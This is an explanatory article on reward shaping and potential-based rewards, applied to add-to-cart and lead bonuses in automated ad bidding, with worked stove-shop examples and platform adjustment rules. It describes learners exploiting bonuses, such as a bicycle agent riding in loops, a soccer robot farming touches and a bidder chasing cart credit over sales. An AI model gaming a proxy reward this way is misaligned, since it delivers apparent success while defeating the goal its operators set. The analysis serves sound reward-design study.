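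Some rewards pass the test in one environment without being potential-based. Suppose chance decides between two next states with equal odds, whatever the learner does, and F is 1 for one state and −1 for the other. Nothing later cancels these rewards, so the total depends on the route, but on average they add nothing to any policy's return. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between possible next states without changing the average. The designer needs to know the odds exactly. If one action shifts them to 60:40 in favour of the rewarded state, that action earns an extra 0.2 on average, and F can change the optimal policy for some base rewards.

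When the base reward is fixed as well, many more changes are harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe them all with one condition. A new reward R′ keeps the same best actions in every state if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[ R′ + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for the actions that were best before and for no others. The numbers Ψ(s) are then the optimal values under the new reward. The condition is of little help in designing a bonus, because checking it requires knowing which actions are best.

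### Bonuses that the learner pays back

Since 1999, researchers have looked for methods that work with more kinds of bonus and still protect the optimum. Much of this work concerns intrinsic motivation, which means rewarding a program for exploring, such as when it sees something new. Novelty depends on what the program has already seen, so the reward isn't a function of a single move. The reward can also distract the program from its task. Forbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program rewarded for images it could not predict became "addicted" to a screen showing random images.

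Their first remedy, potential-based intrinsic motivation, gives the exploration rewards as usual and cancels them with a penalty at the end of the episode. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a three-step episode brings exploration rewards of 5 and 2 on its first two moves. Their discounted total is 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8. A reward on the third move is weighted by 0.9² = 0.81, so the penalty is 6.8/0.81, or about 8.4, which brings the discounted total to zero. Because this is true of every episode, the modified exploration rewards don't favor any policy, and the best policy for the task stays the best.

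This is consistent with the 1999 converse. If the state includes everything that has happened so far in an episode, the learner's running total of exploration rewards can serve as a potential. Any reward is then a difference of potentials, and requiring the potential to be zero at the end of the episode produces the final deduction.

Forbes and colleagues also propose a more general method, generalised reward matching, in which the designer can spread the deductions over the episode, provided they cancel all the added reward by the end. They prove that every potential-based shaping reward can be written this way. Both methods require that the reward for a step not depend on what the learner does later, which excludes most rewards for "empowerment", the learner's influence over its own future states. In two small test environments, MiniGrid DoorKey and Cliff Walking, the methods kept the learner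 from settling on a worse policy, and some versions sped up training.

Exploration rewards are harder to offset in long episodes. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, offsetting a reward of 1 on the first step takes a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. Earlier penalties are smaller, but they also cancel the encouragement to explore sooner. In 2025, members of the same research group reported that these methods were unsuitable for long episodes that need a lot of exploration, such as those in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

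Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping is an alternative that lets the shaping total depend on the learner's actions, as long as the best actions remain the best. If two actions are worth 10 and 8 on the task, potential-based shaping has to change both values by the same amount. Under the wider rule, the worse action may gain more than the better one, provided the difference is less than 2, and the better action may gain any amount more than the worse. This allows stronger encouragement, but the learner has to estimate the gap between the actions during training, so the protection depends on how accurate those estimates are.

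### An attempt to convert any bonus

In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin, Vrancx and Nowé tried to let designers use the bonus they wanted and keep the guarantee. Forbes and colleagues call their method the first ready-made way to turn a reward function into a potential-based one. The method uses potentials that depend on both state and action, and the program learns these potentials while it learns the task.

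Let B(s, a) be the bonus the designer would like to pay. The program learns Φ as if it were the value function of a task whose reward is −B. Once it has finished learning Φ, the following holds on average:

Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a). The left side is the shaping reward, so the learner receives a potential-based reward that equals the desired bonus on average.

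The two-routes argument gives a reason to doubt this. If one route earns more of the bonus than another, some base reward will lead the learner to take the wrong route. Writing the same bonus as a difference of potentials can't prevent that. The problem is the start term, −Φ(s, a). If all potentials are zero when training begins, this term is zero for the first action, so the learner seems to have nothing to add back. By a later decision, the potentials have changed, and the start term differs between the actions.

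Suppose the learner later reaches a state where action A is worth 10 on the task and action B is worth 8, and the episode ends after either. The designer wants to give a bonus of 5 for B. The learned potentials are 0 for A and −5 for B, so the values with shaping are 10 for A and 8 + 5 = 13 for B. The learner chooses B and earns 2 less on the task than it would with A. Adding the potentials back would restore the values to 10 and 8, but then the bonus would no longer affect the choice.

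Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, published the correction in 2022. They proved that the conversion preserves the optimum for the first action of a trajectory but not always for later ones. They proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping instead, which reduces the weight of the shaping reward to zero during training. After that, the learner maximises only the base reward, so the shaping reward can take any form.

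In the bicycle example, a weight of w reduces the bonus for each move forward to 3w. A loop then earns 3w − 2, which is negative once w falls below two-thirds. Until then, riding in circles is still the best policy, and a learner that has picked up the habit needs enough further training to lose it. Forbes and colleagues point out that removing the bonus early gives the learner less help, while removing it late gives the bonus more time to mislead. An advertiser who starts with add-to-carts and later switches the campaign to purchases faces a similar choice of timing, except that the switch happens all at once.

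## What does a bidder pursue when add-to-carts are rewarded for their own sake?

A fixed credit for every add-to-cart is like the plain bonus in the bicycle example, because it rewards a step towards the goal and isn't taken back when the shopper goes no further. A bidder can't collect the credit by riding in circles, but it can favour clicks from people who often fill carts, and they aren't always the people who buy.

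### Two audiences

In this invented example, the tent shop also sells a camping stove, and each sale is worth $50 to it. Audience A is people who like to browse outdoor gear, and audience B is people who have searched for this stove by name. A click costs $1 from either audience. Every 100 clicks from A bring 20 add-to-carts and 2 purchases, while every 100 from B bring 6 add-to-carts and 3 purchases. Every buyer adds the stove to a cart first.

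If only purchases count, 100 clicks from A earn $100 and 100 clicks from B earn $150. With a budget of $1,000, the best policy is to buy 1,000 clicks from B, which bring 30 sales, compared with 20 if the same money is spent on A.

Now the shop adds a bonus of b dollars for each add-to-cart. Per 100 clicks, the bidder's credit is

A: 100 + 20b  B: 150 + 6b

A comes out ahead when 14b is more than 50, which means a bonus above 50/14, or about $3.57.

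| What counts | Credit per 100 clicks from A | Credit per 100 clicks from B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases only | $100 | $150 | B |
| Purchases, plus $2 per cart | $140 | $162 | B |
| Purchases, plus $5 per cart | $200 | $180 | A |
| Purchases and carts, all equal | 22 conversions | 9 conversions | A |

When each add-to-cart earns $5 of credit, the bidder moves its whole $1,000 budget to A. Its total credit rises from $1,800 to $2,000, but sales fall from 30 to 20. An advertiser who looks only at total credit would think the campaign had improved.

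The last row of the table shows Target CPA, whose equal weighting amounts to a bonus of $50 per cart, 14 times the threshold.

The threshold also rises with the product's price. B's advantage is one purchase per 100 clicks, so for a product worth v dollars, A overtakes B when b is above v/14. For a $200 tent with the same cart and purchase rates, the threshold is $14.29, so a $5 bonus would leave B ahead. At half price, the stove's threshold would drop to $1.79. A single bonus for the whole shop can therefore be harmless for one product and harmful for another.

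The bonus fails the test from Jenner and colleagues, which needs no purchase data. The test requires the policies to be equally good when the bonus is the only reward, but at $5 per cart, 100 clicks earn $100 from A and $30 from B. Because of this $70 difference, the bonus puts A first in this example for any product worth less than $70.

In a real auction, spending shifts gradually toward A, starting well before the bonus is large enough to rank A above B, because clicks come at many prices and the bidder bids in proportion to the value it predicts. With purchases only, it bids 1.5 times as much for a click from B as for one from A. With a $2 bonus, it still bids more for B, but only 1.16 times as much. The bidder now wins some clicks from A that it would have left to competitors, and if the budget is tight, it buys fewer clicks from B as a result.

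### A value computed from real sales

The $5 was arbitrary, so the shop might try to estimate a cart's actual value. The calculator in Google's *Calculate conversion values to bid effectively* multiplies the average value of a sale by the share of people who go from the early event to a sale. If the shop has bought 100 clicks from each audience, it has recorded 26 carts and 5 purchases. This makes a cart worth 5/26 of $50, or $9.62.

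Suppose the shop now counts only carts, each at this pooled average value. Google recommends bidding on one stage of the customer's journey at a time, and counting both stages would count the shop's revenue twice. Per 100 clicks, A now scores $192 and B scores $58, which add up to the $250 the audiences earned together. But a cart from A is worth only $5, because one in ten leads to a sale, and a cart from B is worth $25, because half of them do. The pooled average therefore overvalues A's carts and undervalues B's, and it favours A far more strongly than the arbitrary $5 did.

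The average reflects the mix of people who clicked while the shop was measuring, but the bidder controls that mix, and the new value rewards changing it. If the bidder moves all 200 clicks to A, it gets $385 in credit for 40 carts, and the shop sells four stoves for a total of $200. If all 200 clicks came from B, the bidder would get $115 in credit and the shop would make $300 in sales.

Updating the average value per cart doesn't help. After the move to A, the shop records 4 purchases from 40 carts, so the value of a cart falls to $5. At that value, A still scores $100 per 100 clicks and B scores $30. Any single positive value per cart ranks the audiences by their number of carts, so a correction lowers the bids for both but leaves A first.

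*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target in one set of data doesn't show that the policy that maximises the proxy also maximises the target. In the stove example, the correlation between filling a cart and buying is about 0.41 across the 200 visitors in the shop's records, and it is positive within each audience too. A visitor who fills a cart is therefore more likely to buy than one who doesn't. But the bidder needs to know whether an audience that fills more carts also buys more, and here it doesn't.

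The same analysis recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressure it will guide. For the shop, that means counting stoves sold after the bidder has reallocated the budget. The share of carts that led to sales before the reallocation is not enough to validate the proxy.

Google's *Your guide to value-based bidding* recommends average values only to advertisers who can't report the value of each transaction, and advises bidding on the actions closest to the final sale. Google's *Conversion Values Best Practices* warns that one fixed value per action may not capture how much transactions vary. In the stove example, the average misleads even though every order is worth $50, because the two audiences finish their purchases at different rates. Separate values of $5 and $25 would correct this, if the shop knew them.

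### Counting the same person again

So far, each shopper has filled a cart at most once. In practice, a shopper may add the stove, remove it to look at another model and then add it again. The shopper has then made two add-to-carts but is no closer to buying than after the first.

Rewarding add-to-carts for their own sake creates the same problem as the bicycle's loop, because the bidder can keep collecting reward without producing sales. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example of a soccer robot that is rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring. The accumulated reward for touching the ball can outweigh the reward for goals. Unlike the robot, the bidder can't repeat the rewarded action itself. It can only buy more clicks from the kind of shoppers who repeatedly add items to their carts without buying.

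An advertiser's counting setting determines whether a second add-to-cart after the same ad click earns credit. According to Google's *About conversion counting options*, the advertiser can choose, for each conversion action, to count every conversion that follows a click or only one. "Every" is the default for website actions. The advertiser can also see a "repeat rate", the number of conversions under "Every" divided by the number under "One".

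Suppose the browsers in audience A who add to cart do so 1.5 times on average, while those in B never repeat. A's 20 carts per 100 clicks become 30. With the $5 bonus, A's total rises from $200 to $250 while B's stays at $180, and the bonus above which A outscores B falls from $3.57 to $2.08. Setting the count to "One" removes the extra credit for repeats and returns A to 20 carts and $200. A still leads B by $20 because a larger share of its shoppers add to cart.

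*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for programs that learn to find keys and open doors in simulated rooms. Limiting a bonus to once per episode stops the program from piling up rewards, but the bonus can still change which course of action scores best. The paper also includes a simple check for piled-up rewards, which raises a warning when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 while the program completes fewer than 20% of its tasks. An advertiser can look for the same pattern, a high credited total with few sales, although this alone doesn't prove that repeated add-to-carts are the cause.

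Google's "One" setting doesn't fully prevent repeated credit either, because it counts one conversion per ad click, not one per person. If someone empties the cart, clicks another ad and adds the stove again, the bidder gets a second credit. This loop is closer to the bicycle's, since the bidder can keep it going by bidding for the same person again. If a click costs $1 and an add-to-cart is valued at $5, a shopper who refills the cart after every click brings in $5 of credit for each $1 spent, but may never buy anything. A shop that wants to count each person once has to filter out repeat add-to-carts before reporting them.

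### A looser cost target

Under Target CPA, additional conversions also change how much the bidder may spend. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, write the bidder's task as maximising the total counted value subject to

total cost ≤ T × total counted value

where T is the target. If every conversion counts as 1, the right-hand side is the target times the number of conversions. With a target of $40, each additional add-to-cart therefore allows another $40 of spending. Nothing ties that money to the shopper who filled the cart. The limit applies to the campaign as a whole, so cheap carts from one audience can pay for expensive clicks from another.

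The bidding rule from *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* shows the size of the effect. If the winner of an auction pays its own bid, instead of every click costing $1, the bid for a click is the target times the expected number of conversions from that click.

| Events counted | Target | Bid for a click from A | Bid for a click from B | Cost per purchase from A | Cost per purchase from B |
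|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | $40 | $0.80 | $1.20 | $40 | $40 |
| Purchases and carts | $40 | $8.80 | $3.60 | $440 | $120 |
| Purchases and carts | $6.45 | $1.42 | $0.58 | $71 | $19 |

In the first row, the bidder pays the same for a purchase from either audience. In the second, the shop also counts add-to-carts as conversions, without changing the target. The campaign still meets its target of $40 per conversion exactly, but a $50 stove now costs up to $440 to sell. A limited budget would run out quickly at these bids.

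Lowering the target, the obvious remedy, corrects how much the bidder spends but not its preference for A. Google's *Stay on Maximize conversions with a Target CPA* covers the opposite change, from an early event to a later one such as a purchase, and tells advertisers to raise the target to match. By the same logic, a shop that adds an early event should lower it. With 100 clicks from each audience, five purchases at a target of $40 allow $200 of spending. The same clicks bring 31 purchases and add-to-carts in total, so the equivalent target is $200/31, or $6.45. In the third row, this target brings spending back to a sensible level, but the bidder still bids more than twice as much for A as for B and pays $71 for each purchase from A.

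Sarah Stemen, a search advertising manager, describes an extreme case in Search Engine Journal's *How To Fix Google Ads Smart Bidding Issues*. She says the numbers are fictional but the pattern is common. A campaign counts button clicks and started checkouts as primary conversions. It spends $5,400 on 4,000 ad clicks and reports a 62% conversion rate, or about 2,480 conversions at $2.18 each. It made 37 sales, each costing $146 in advertising. Stemen says the bidder is "executing the instructions perfectly".

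A limited budget can keep a campaign's cost per conversion below its target, so the advertiser may not notice that the target is too loose. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target of $10 and an actual cost of $5. Since August 17, 2026, Google's bidder has steered such campaigns closer to the stated target, so this campaign's cost would rise towards $10 unless the advertiser lowered the target to $5. The change covers search and shopping campaigns, among others. It makes outdated targets more expensive, including those set for purchases and never revised when the advertiser began counting add-to-carts as well.

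*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) observes that when the average conversion costs exactly the target, maximising conversions is the same as maximising spending. A bidder that hits its target exactly will therefore spend all the extra money that counting add-to-carts allows, up to its budget.

### Sign-ups and leads

In a shop where every buyer has to fill a cart, nobody can buy without an add-to-cart, but many people buy without signing up for the mailing list, and others sign up for a discount code and never buy. Ranking audiences by sign-ups can therefore be even less reliable than ranking them by carts. In the stove example, an audience with no carts can't bring any sales, but one with no sign-ups might bring plenty.

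A sign-up may be worth something by itself, because the shop can email a subscriber without paying for another ad. If those emails lead to sales that the ad platform never records, the value of those sales belongs in the base reward, and only credit beyond that value is a bonus. An abandoned cart is worth much less to the shop, unless the shop also has the shopper's email address.

Leads, such as requests for a quote, matter most to businesses that close sales by phone or in person. An insurer's website may record nothing after the quote request, so the lead is the last event the bidder can learn from unless the insurer uploads its later sales. Google's calculator divides the path from a lead to a sale into several stages. Suppose 40% of leads pass a first check, half of those are ready to talk to a salesperson, and a quarter of those buy a policy worth $2,000. The calculator would value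 a lead at 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 × $2,000 = $100. These percentages are averages over past leads, so all three can be too high if the bidder finds an audience that fills in forms carelessly.

One advantage of lead forms over carts is that the business decides what to ask. Google's *Value-based bidding best practices* notes that particular answers may indicate a better lead, and suggests giving such leads different values. An insurer could assign a higher value to someone whose current policy ends next month than to someone who is only comparing prices. A cart contains products and prices, which are weaker evidence of whether the shopper intends to pay.

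Repeats are a problem here too. In one of Google's examples, the same person fills in three forms for car insurance and two for home insurance. The "One" setting counts two conversions, one for each kind of insurance, while "Every" counts five. Google recommends "One" for leads, but the default for many website actions is "Every", so advertisers have to change it. The Doctor Ads' *Google Says Count a Lead Once* reports that 51.1% of the lead-type actions used for bidding in one agency's accounts in July 2026 counted every conversion. How much harm this does depends on the repeat rate. At a rate of 1.4, about 29% of the counted leads are repeats, while at 1.0 the setting makes no difference.

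### When the bonus does no harm

The threshold calculation works for any two audiences. Let A have more carts and B more purchases per 100 clicks. The bonus leaves B in first place as long as

b < v × (B's purchases − A's purchases) / (A's carts − B's carts)

A small enough bonus therefore doesn't change the order of these two audiences. With many audiences, the bonus has to stay below the smallest threshold among the pairs, which may be tiny. If B brought 2.1 purchases per 100 clicks instead of 3, the threshold would be 36 cents, but choosing A would then cost the shop only $5 per 100 clicks. In general, when the bonus makes the bidder choose A, the shop loses at most b times the difference in carts. With a bonus of 50 cents and a difference of 14 carts, that is at most $7 per 100 clicks, whatever the purchase rates are. Under Target CPA, the shop can't limit its loss by keeping the bonus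 small.

A small bonus may not help much either, because it leaves the chance variation in purchases unchanged. At $3 per cart, B is still ahead, but its lead shrinks from $50 to $8 per 100 clicks. The difference in purchase value between two batches of 100 clicks has a standard deviation of about $112, so the smaller lead is harder to detect.

A bonus of any size also leaves the ranking of audiences unchanged if carts and purchases rank them in the same order. Replace A with an audience C that brings 10 carts and 4 purchases per 100 clicks. C beats B on both measures, so no bonus can put B first, and counting carts makes C's lead easier to see. The size of the bids can still be wrong. If only carts count, the bidder bids 1.67 times as much for C as for B, but purchases justify only 1.33 times as much. The bids are right only if the same share of carts leads to a sale for every audience,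 device, hour and search term that the bidder can tell apart, including those the advertiser hasn't thought to compare. The pooled average is correct under the same condition.

Practitioners disagree about how often these conditions hold. Stemen is stricter than Hopkins and would "almost never" make a cart or a started checkout a primary conversion, whatever its volume. Google advises bidding on the action closest to the sale, but also on one with at least 15 conversions a month. For the tent shop, the first criterion favors sales, while the second favors carts, because the shop gets 32 carts a month but only six sales.

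Such a shop can hardly check whether its audiences resemble A and B. Under the usual standards for a statistical test (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it needs about 3,800 clicks from each audience to tell a purchase rate of 2% from one of 3%. At 400 clicks a month, split evenly, that takes 19 months. Telling a cart rate of 20% from one of 6% takes fewer than 90 clicks from each, or about two weeks. The bidder would have good evidence that A adds to cart more often long before anyone could show that B buys more stoves.

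## What would a potential-based micro-conversion look like?

The stove shop's $5 bonus moved the budget to audience A because the shop never took the bonus back. With a potential-based micro-conversion, the shop also pays $5 when a shopper fills a cart, but it takes the $5 back when the journey ends, whether or not the shopper buys.

### Credit and reversal

Give the state *cart* a potential of $5, and give *visitor*, *purchased* and *left* a potential of zero. Without discounting (γ = 1), the shaping reward for a move is the new state's potential minus the old one's:

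- *visitor* to *cart* earns 5 − 0 = $5
- *cart* to *purchased* earns 0 − 5 = −$5, on top of the $50 for the sale
- *cart* to *left* earns 0 − 5 = −$5
- staying in the same state earns nothing

A buyer adds 5 + 50 − 5 = $50 to the total, and a shopper who abandons the cart adds 5 − 5 = $0. For 100 clicks from A, the shop credits A with $100 for 20 carts, then subtracts $10 for the two buyers and $90 for the other 18 shoppers. The credits cancel, so A's total equals its sales of $100. The shop credits B with $30, then subtracts $15 for buyers and $15 for the rest, so B's total is $150 and B ranks first again.

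If a shop reverses the credit only at purchase, the credit for every abandoned cart stays in place. A shop might do this because its website records purchases but has no event for when a shopper gives up.

| Credits the shop takes back | Total per 100 clicks from A | Total per 100 clicks from B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the plain bonus) | $200 | $180 | A |
| Only those of buyers | $190 | $165 | A |
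| Only those of non-buyers | $110 | $165 | B |
| All | $100 | $150 | B |

Reversing the credit only at purchase is slightly worse than never reversing it. A's lead grows from $20 to $25, because only buyers' credit is reversed and B has more buyers. A now overtakes B when the bonus exceeds $3.33, down from $3.57.

Reversing it only for non-buyers also works here, but for a different reason. It amounts to valuing each $50 sale at $55, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, as Ng and colleagues note in the 1999 paper. This guarantee would no longer hold if the shop sold goods at different prices, since an extra $5 adds 2.5% to the value of a $200 tent sale but 50% to that of a $10 set of pegs.

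With full reversal, the size of the credit has no effect on the final totals. Even the pooled average of $9.62 per cart, which strongly favoured A when used as a plain value, would cancel out. Repeated add-to-carts also earn no extra credit. Adding a second stove to a cart that already has one leaves the shopper in the same state and earns nothing, while emptying the cart subtracts $5 and refilling it adds the $5 back. For this to work, the shop has to record removals or allow each person only one open credit at a time.

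### A longer funnel

Suppose the shop also tracks the start of checkout but gives that state a potential of zero. When a shopper moves from the cart to the checkout, the bidder loses $5, just as it would if the shopper had left. The credits still cancel by the end, but the bidder is penalized along the way for a step towards the sale. The potential should therefore keep rising as the shopper gets closer to buying.

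Ng and colleagues tested a potential of this kind in 1999. As Klassen describes the experiment, an agent in a square grid had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Each step earned −1, and the state included which flags the agent already had. The potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals reached so far and t is an estimate of the steps the whole task takes. There are five subgoals, the four flags and the goal, so each accounts for about a fifth of t. The 0.5 is there because the agent is, on average, halfway to its next subgoal. If t is 50, the potential is −45 at the start and rises by 10 with each flag to −5. The goal has a potential of zero, so the last move adds 5.

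Ng and colleagues compared learning with no shaping, with Φ₀, and with Φ₁, a more finely tuned estimate. According to Forbes and colleagues, the potential sped up learning to reach the series of goals. A rough count of completed stages can therefore be a useful potential, at least in a small simulated grid.

An online shop has a similar sequence. Its four flags could be the product view, the add-to-cart, the start of checkout and the entry of payment details, with the purchase as the goal. Here is one possible set of potentials for the stove:

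| Stage | Potential | Credit on arriving from the stage before | Reversal if the shopper leaves from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product viewed | $2 | $2 | −$2 |
| Cart filled | $5 | $3 | −$5 |
| Checkout started | $15 | $10 | −$15 |
| Payment details entered | $30 | $15 | −$30 |
| Purchased | $0 | −$30, plus $50 for the sale | None |

The steps are uneven because the chance of a sale doesn't rise by the same amount at each stage. Shoppers can also skip stages or go back. If a shopper leaves the checkout to edit the cart, the bidder loses $10, then regains it when the shopper returns to the checkout. With a fixed bonus for each stage, the bidder would have been paid again for the return to the checkout without losing anything when the shopper left.

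The flag experiment differs from a shop in how episodes can end. Its episodes end only at the goal, so the potential always starts at −0.9t and finishes at zero. The agent therefore receives the same total shaping reward of 0.9t in every episode and never loses any of it. A shop's visitors can leave at any stage, so the shop needs to reverse the credits for earlier steps when a visitor leaves without buying.

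### Where the episode begins

The start term, −Φ(s₀), is harmless only if the bidder's decisions can't affect it. The bidder decides what to bid, so the episode has to begin before the auction. *Real-Time Bidding by Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (2017) sets up its decision process this way. The program bids on an impression, and its reward depends on the auction result, the cost and the user's response.

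An advertiser's own records often begin at the click, after the bidder has chosen an audience. Suppose the shop also gives each visitor a potential equal to the true value of the click, which is $1 for audience A and $1.50 for audience B. If each episode starts at the click, shaping subtracts this starting potential, which takes $100 off the total for 100 clicks from A and $150 off the total for 100 clicks from B. Both totals fall to zero, so the bidder has no reason to prefer either audience. If the episode instead starts before the auction, in a state with zero potential, winning each click adds back the $1 or $1.50, and the totals return to $100 and $150.

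Reminder ads cause the same trouble with the simpler potentials. Suppose 12% of people who filled a cart yesterday and click on a reminder today buy the stove, which makes each click worth $6. A record that starts with that click starts in *cart*, so it includes the $5 reversal but not the $5 credit, and the click appears to be worth $1. The bidder would then bid too little for some of the shop's best prospects.

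When the episode starts before the auction, the reversal doesn't affect the bid, because the cart will close eventually whether or not the bidder wins. A shop that keeps a separate total for each click can get the same result by assigning the reversal to the click that received the credit.

### Open carts and late reversals

Shoppers rarely tell the shop that they have abandoned a cart, so the shop has to decide when to treat it as abandoned. If the shop's record of the journey ends while the cart is still open, the bidder keeps the whole $5.

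The conversion window, the period after a click in which a sale still counts, provides a natural deadline. Google's *Understand the impact of conversion adjustments* tells advertisers to choose a report end date at least 30 days in the past, or earlier if their window is longer, so that the conversion data are complete. The shop could reverse the credit for every cart still open when the window closes. If someone buys after that, the shop would count the $50 and make no second reversal.

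The credit could also be reversed much sooner. A potential may depend on a cart's age, so a cart could have a potential of $5 for its first six days and zero from the seventh. An ordinary transition from *new cart* to *old cart* then reverses the credit on day seven, and the theorem still applies even though the shopper may buy later.

Discounting makes late reversals incomplete. With γ = 0.99 a day, a reversal 30 days after the credit has a weight of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The bidder receives $5 and gives back the equivalent of $3.70, which leaves $1.30. The potential formula avoids this with a small charge for each day the cart stays open:

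F = γΦ(cart) − Φ(cart) = (γ − 1) × $5 = −$0.05

Thirty of these charges, discounted to the day the shopper filled the cart, add up to the missing $1.30. Alternatively, the shop could take back the credit with interest, as in generalised reward matching. The deduction after 30 days would be $5/0.74, or about $6.76.

Without the daily charge or the interest, A keeps about $23 in leftover credits per 100 clicks and B about $4, assuming buyers purchase almost immediately. B stays ahead, but a credit of more than about $12.80 would put A first. Heavier discounting makes the error far larger. At Meta's discount factor of 0.9998 per minute, a reversal after 30 days has a weight of less than 0.02%, so almost the entire credit remains.

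### What the ad platforms allow

Google Ads has tools that could carry out the reversals, although Google built them for returned goods and cancelled bookings. Google's *About conversion adjustments* describes two kinds of adjustment. A restatement changes a conversion's value but not the number of conversions, so it affects only value-based strategies such as Target ROAS. A retraction removes the conversion, so it also affects Target CPA.

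Under Target CPA, the shop would have to retract conversions. It would start with 22 conversions per 100 clicks from A and nine from B. After the retractions, only the sales would remain, two from A and three from B. Under Target ROAS, it could report each cart at $5 and retract it later.

The shop has to identify each website conversion by an order number or transaction ID. An add-to-cart normally has neither, so the shop would need to create an ID for each cart, send it with the event and keep it for the retraction. According to Google's *Import conversion adjustments*, the API accepts adjustments for website actions, uploaded clicks and conversions from Salesforce, and returns an error for other types. The shop wouldn't need to work out which carts came from ads, because Google advises uploading every adjustment and reports an error for any it can't match to a click.

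The deadline is a more serious obstacle. Google's *How to adjust your conversions* allows adjustments for 55 days, but says that automated bidding can read them only if they arrive within seven days after the conversion is first recorded. *About conversion adjustments* gives the seven-day limit only for hotel ads, saying that bidding ignores later adjustments, so it is unclear whether the limit applies to ordinary search campaigns. A Google support reply in *Is there a time limit for Conversion Adjustments?* puts the longer deadline at 54 days rather than 55.

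If the seven-day limit does apply, a 30-day settlement would fail without the reports showing it. Suppose buyers check out within a week. The bidder would use their reversals but ignore those for abandoned carts, which arrive on day 30. The reports would show the correct $100 and $150, but the bidder would use $190 and $165, the same totals as if the shop had reversed the credit only at purchase. The safe choice is therefore to settle every cart within seven days. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads API streamlines conversion adjustment uploads* reported that Google dropped the 24-hour waiting period for its programming interface in September 2024, so a shop that uses the interface can also start early.

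Retraction has an advantage over a hand-built scheme because it removes whatever the shop originally credited, even if the shop has since changed the value of a cart. But it is permanent, so a shopper's next cart needs a new ID. Frequent changes to the credit are still unwise, because Google says Smart Bidding needs time to learn when the scale of conversion values changes.

Other platforms offer less support for adjusting uploaded conversions. The *Adjust uploaded conversions API Reference* from Zernio, a software vendor, lists Google Ads, Impact and Microsoft Ads' offline conversion goals as the places where its customers can make adjustments. An older Zernio page, *Adjust already-uploaded conversions (Google only)*, states that Meta and LinkedIn have no equivalent.

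### A bidder that waits for the final total

Whether this would help depends on how the bidder learns. As Bahrpeyma points out, the invariance theorem describes the decision process, not the learning algorithm. There is no experiment with reversible cart credits, so the following argument is an inference from the theorem and published bidder designs.

A bidder that waits until each click's account has closed, and then learns from the total, gets $50 for a click that led to a sale and zero for every other click. It would get the same totals if the shop never credited carts. The tent shop, with 32 add-to-carts and six sales a month, would credit all 32 carts, reverse all 32 credits and still have six sales for the bidder to learn from. The scheme therefore does this bidder no harm but gives it no new information.

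### A bidder that learns before the credits cancel

Most advertisers want a bidder that reacts sooner. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Conversion Measurement Doc Updated With Timing & Data Sources* (2026), Google gives Smart Bidding's standard learning phase as seven to 14 days. If the shop waits 30 days to reverse the credit for abandoned carts, the learning phase will end before the shop has reversed any of it.

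The effect depends on how long credits stay open compared with the period the bidder learns from. The following totals assume that clicks arrive evenly and buyers buy immediately.

| Abandoned carts settle after | Bidder learns from | Total per 100 clicks from A | Total per 100 clicks from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Last 30 days | $190 | $165 |
| 30 days | Last 90 days | $130 | $155 |
| 7 days | Last 7 days | $190 | $165 |
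| 7 days | Last 14 days | $145 | $157.50 |
| 7 days | Last 30 days | $121 | $153.50 |

A leads whenever more than two-thirds of the abandoned carts still have open credits. That happens if the bidder uses less than 45 days of data with a 30-day settlement period, or less than 10.5 days with a seven-day period. Waiting doesn't remove the error, because new clicks keep bringing new credits. Reversing the credits also doesn't recover the money the bidder has already spent on clicks from A.

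For such a bidder, the scheme is just a temporary bonus. Smart Bidding is probably this kind of bidder, because Google describes it as predicting the conversions the advertiser counts and lets it receive corrections after the event.

Other reward designs have made bidders short-sighted in a similar way. *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (2018) describes a program that controlled a number λ, where a lower λ meant higher bids. When the program's reward was the immediate result of each step, it had an incentive to keep lowering λ, even though the budget had to last. The paper attributes this to a reward that left out the budget limit. An open cart credit likewise gives the bidder a gain now and leaves the downside for later.

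Refunds provide closer evidence, because they also reverse a credit after the bidder has received it. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often a click on an ad in the shopping app Taobao leads to a purchase that the customer doesn't later return. Recent data understates this rate when purchases are still to come and overstates it when refunds are still to come.

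Luo and colleagues compared two versions of a simple model that learns continuously as events arrive. One predicted kept purchases directly, and its predictions were 24% too high overall. The other predicted the purchase rate and the refund rate separately and combined them:

kept purchases = purchase rate × (1 − refund rate)

Its predictions were only 4% too high. Luo and colleagues say the difference arises mainly because the direct model can't tell a refund from a click that never led to a purchase. Late reversals therefore don't fully explain the difference, but the comparison shows that a learner can receive every reversal and still overestimate the values.

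The two versions ranked clicks almost equally well, scoring 0.7514 and 0.7525 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One likely reason is that products with higher purchase rates mostly had lower refund rates, so purchases before and after refunds gave similar rankings. In the stove shop, by contrast, audience A fills more carts and also abandons a larger share of them (90%, versus 50% for B), so open credits could distort the shop's ranking much more.

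### A bidder that learns the value of a cart

A program that uses Q-learning can update its values before the journey ends, because it updates each one from the estimate for the next state, a method called bootstrapping. The cart credit gives such a program the same head start as an initial guess that a cart is worth $5. Wiewiora proved this equivalence for potentials in general.

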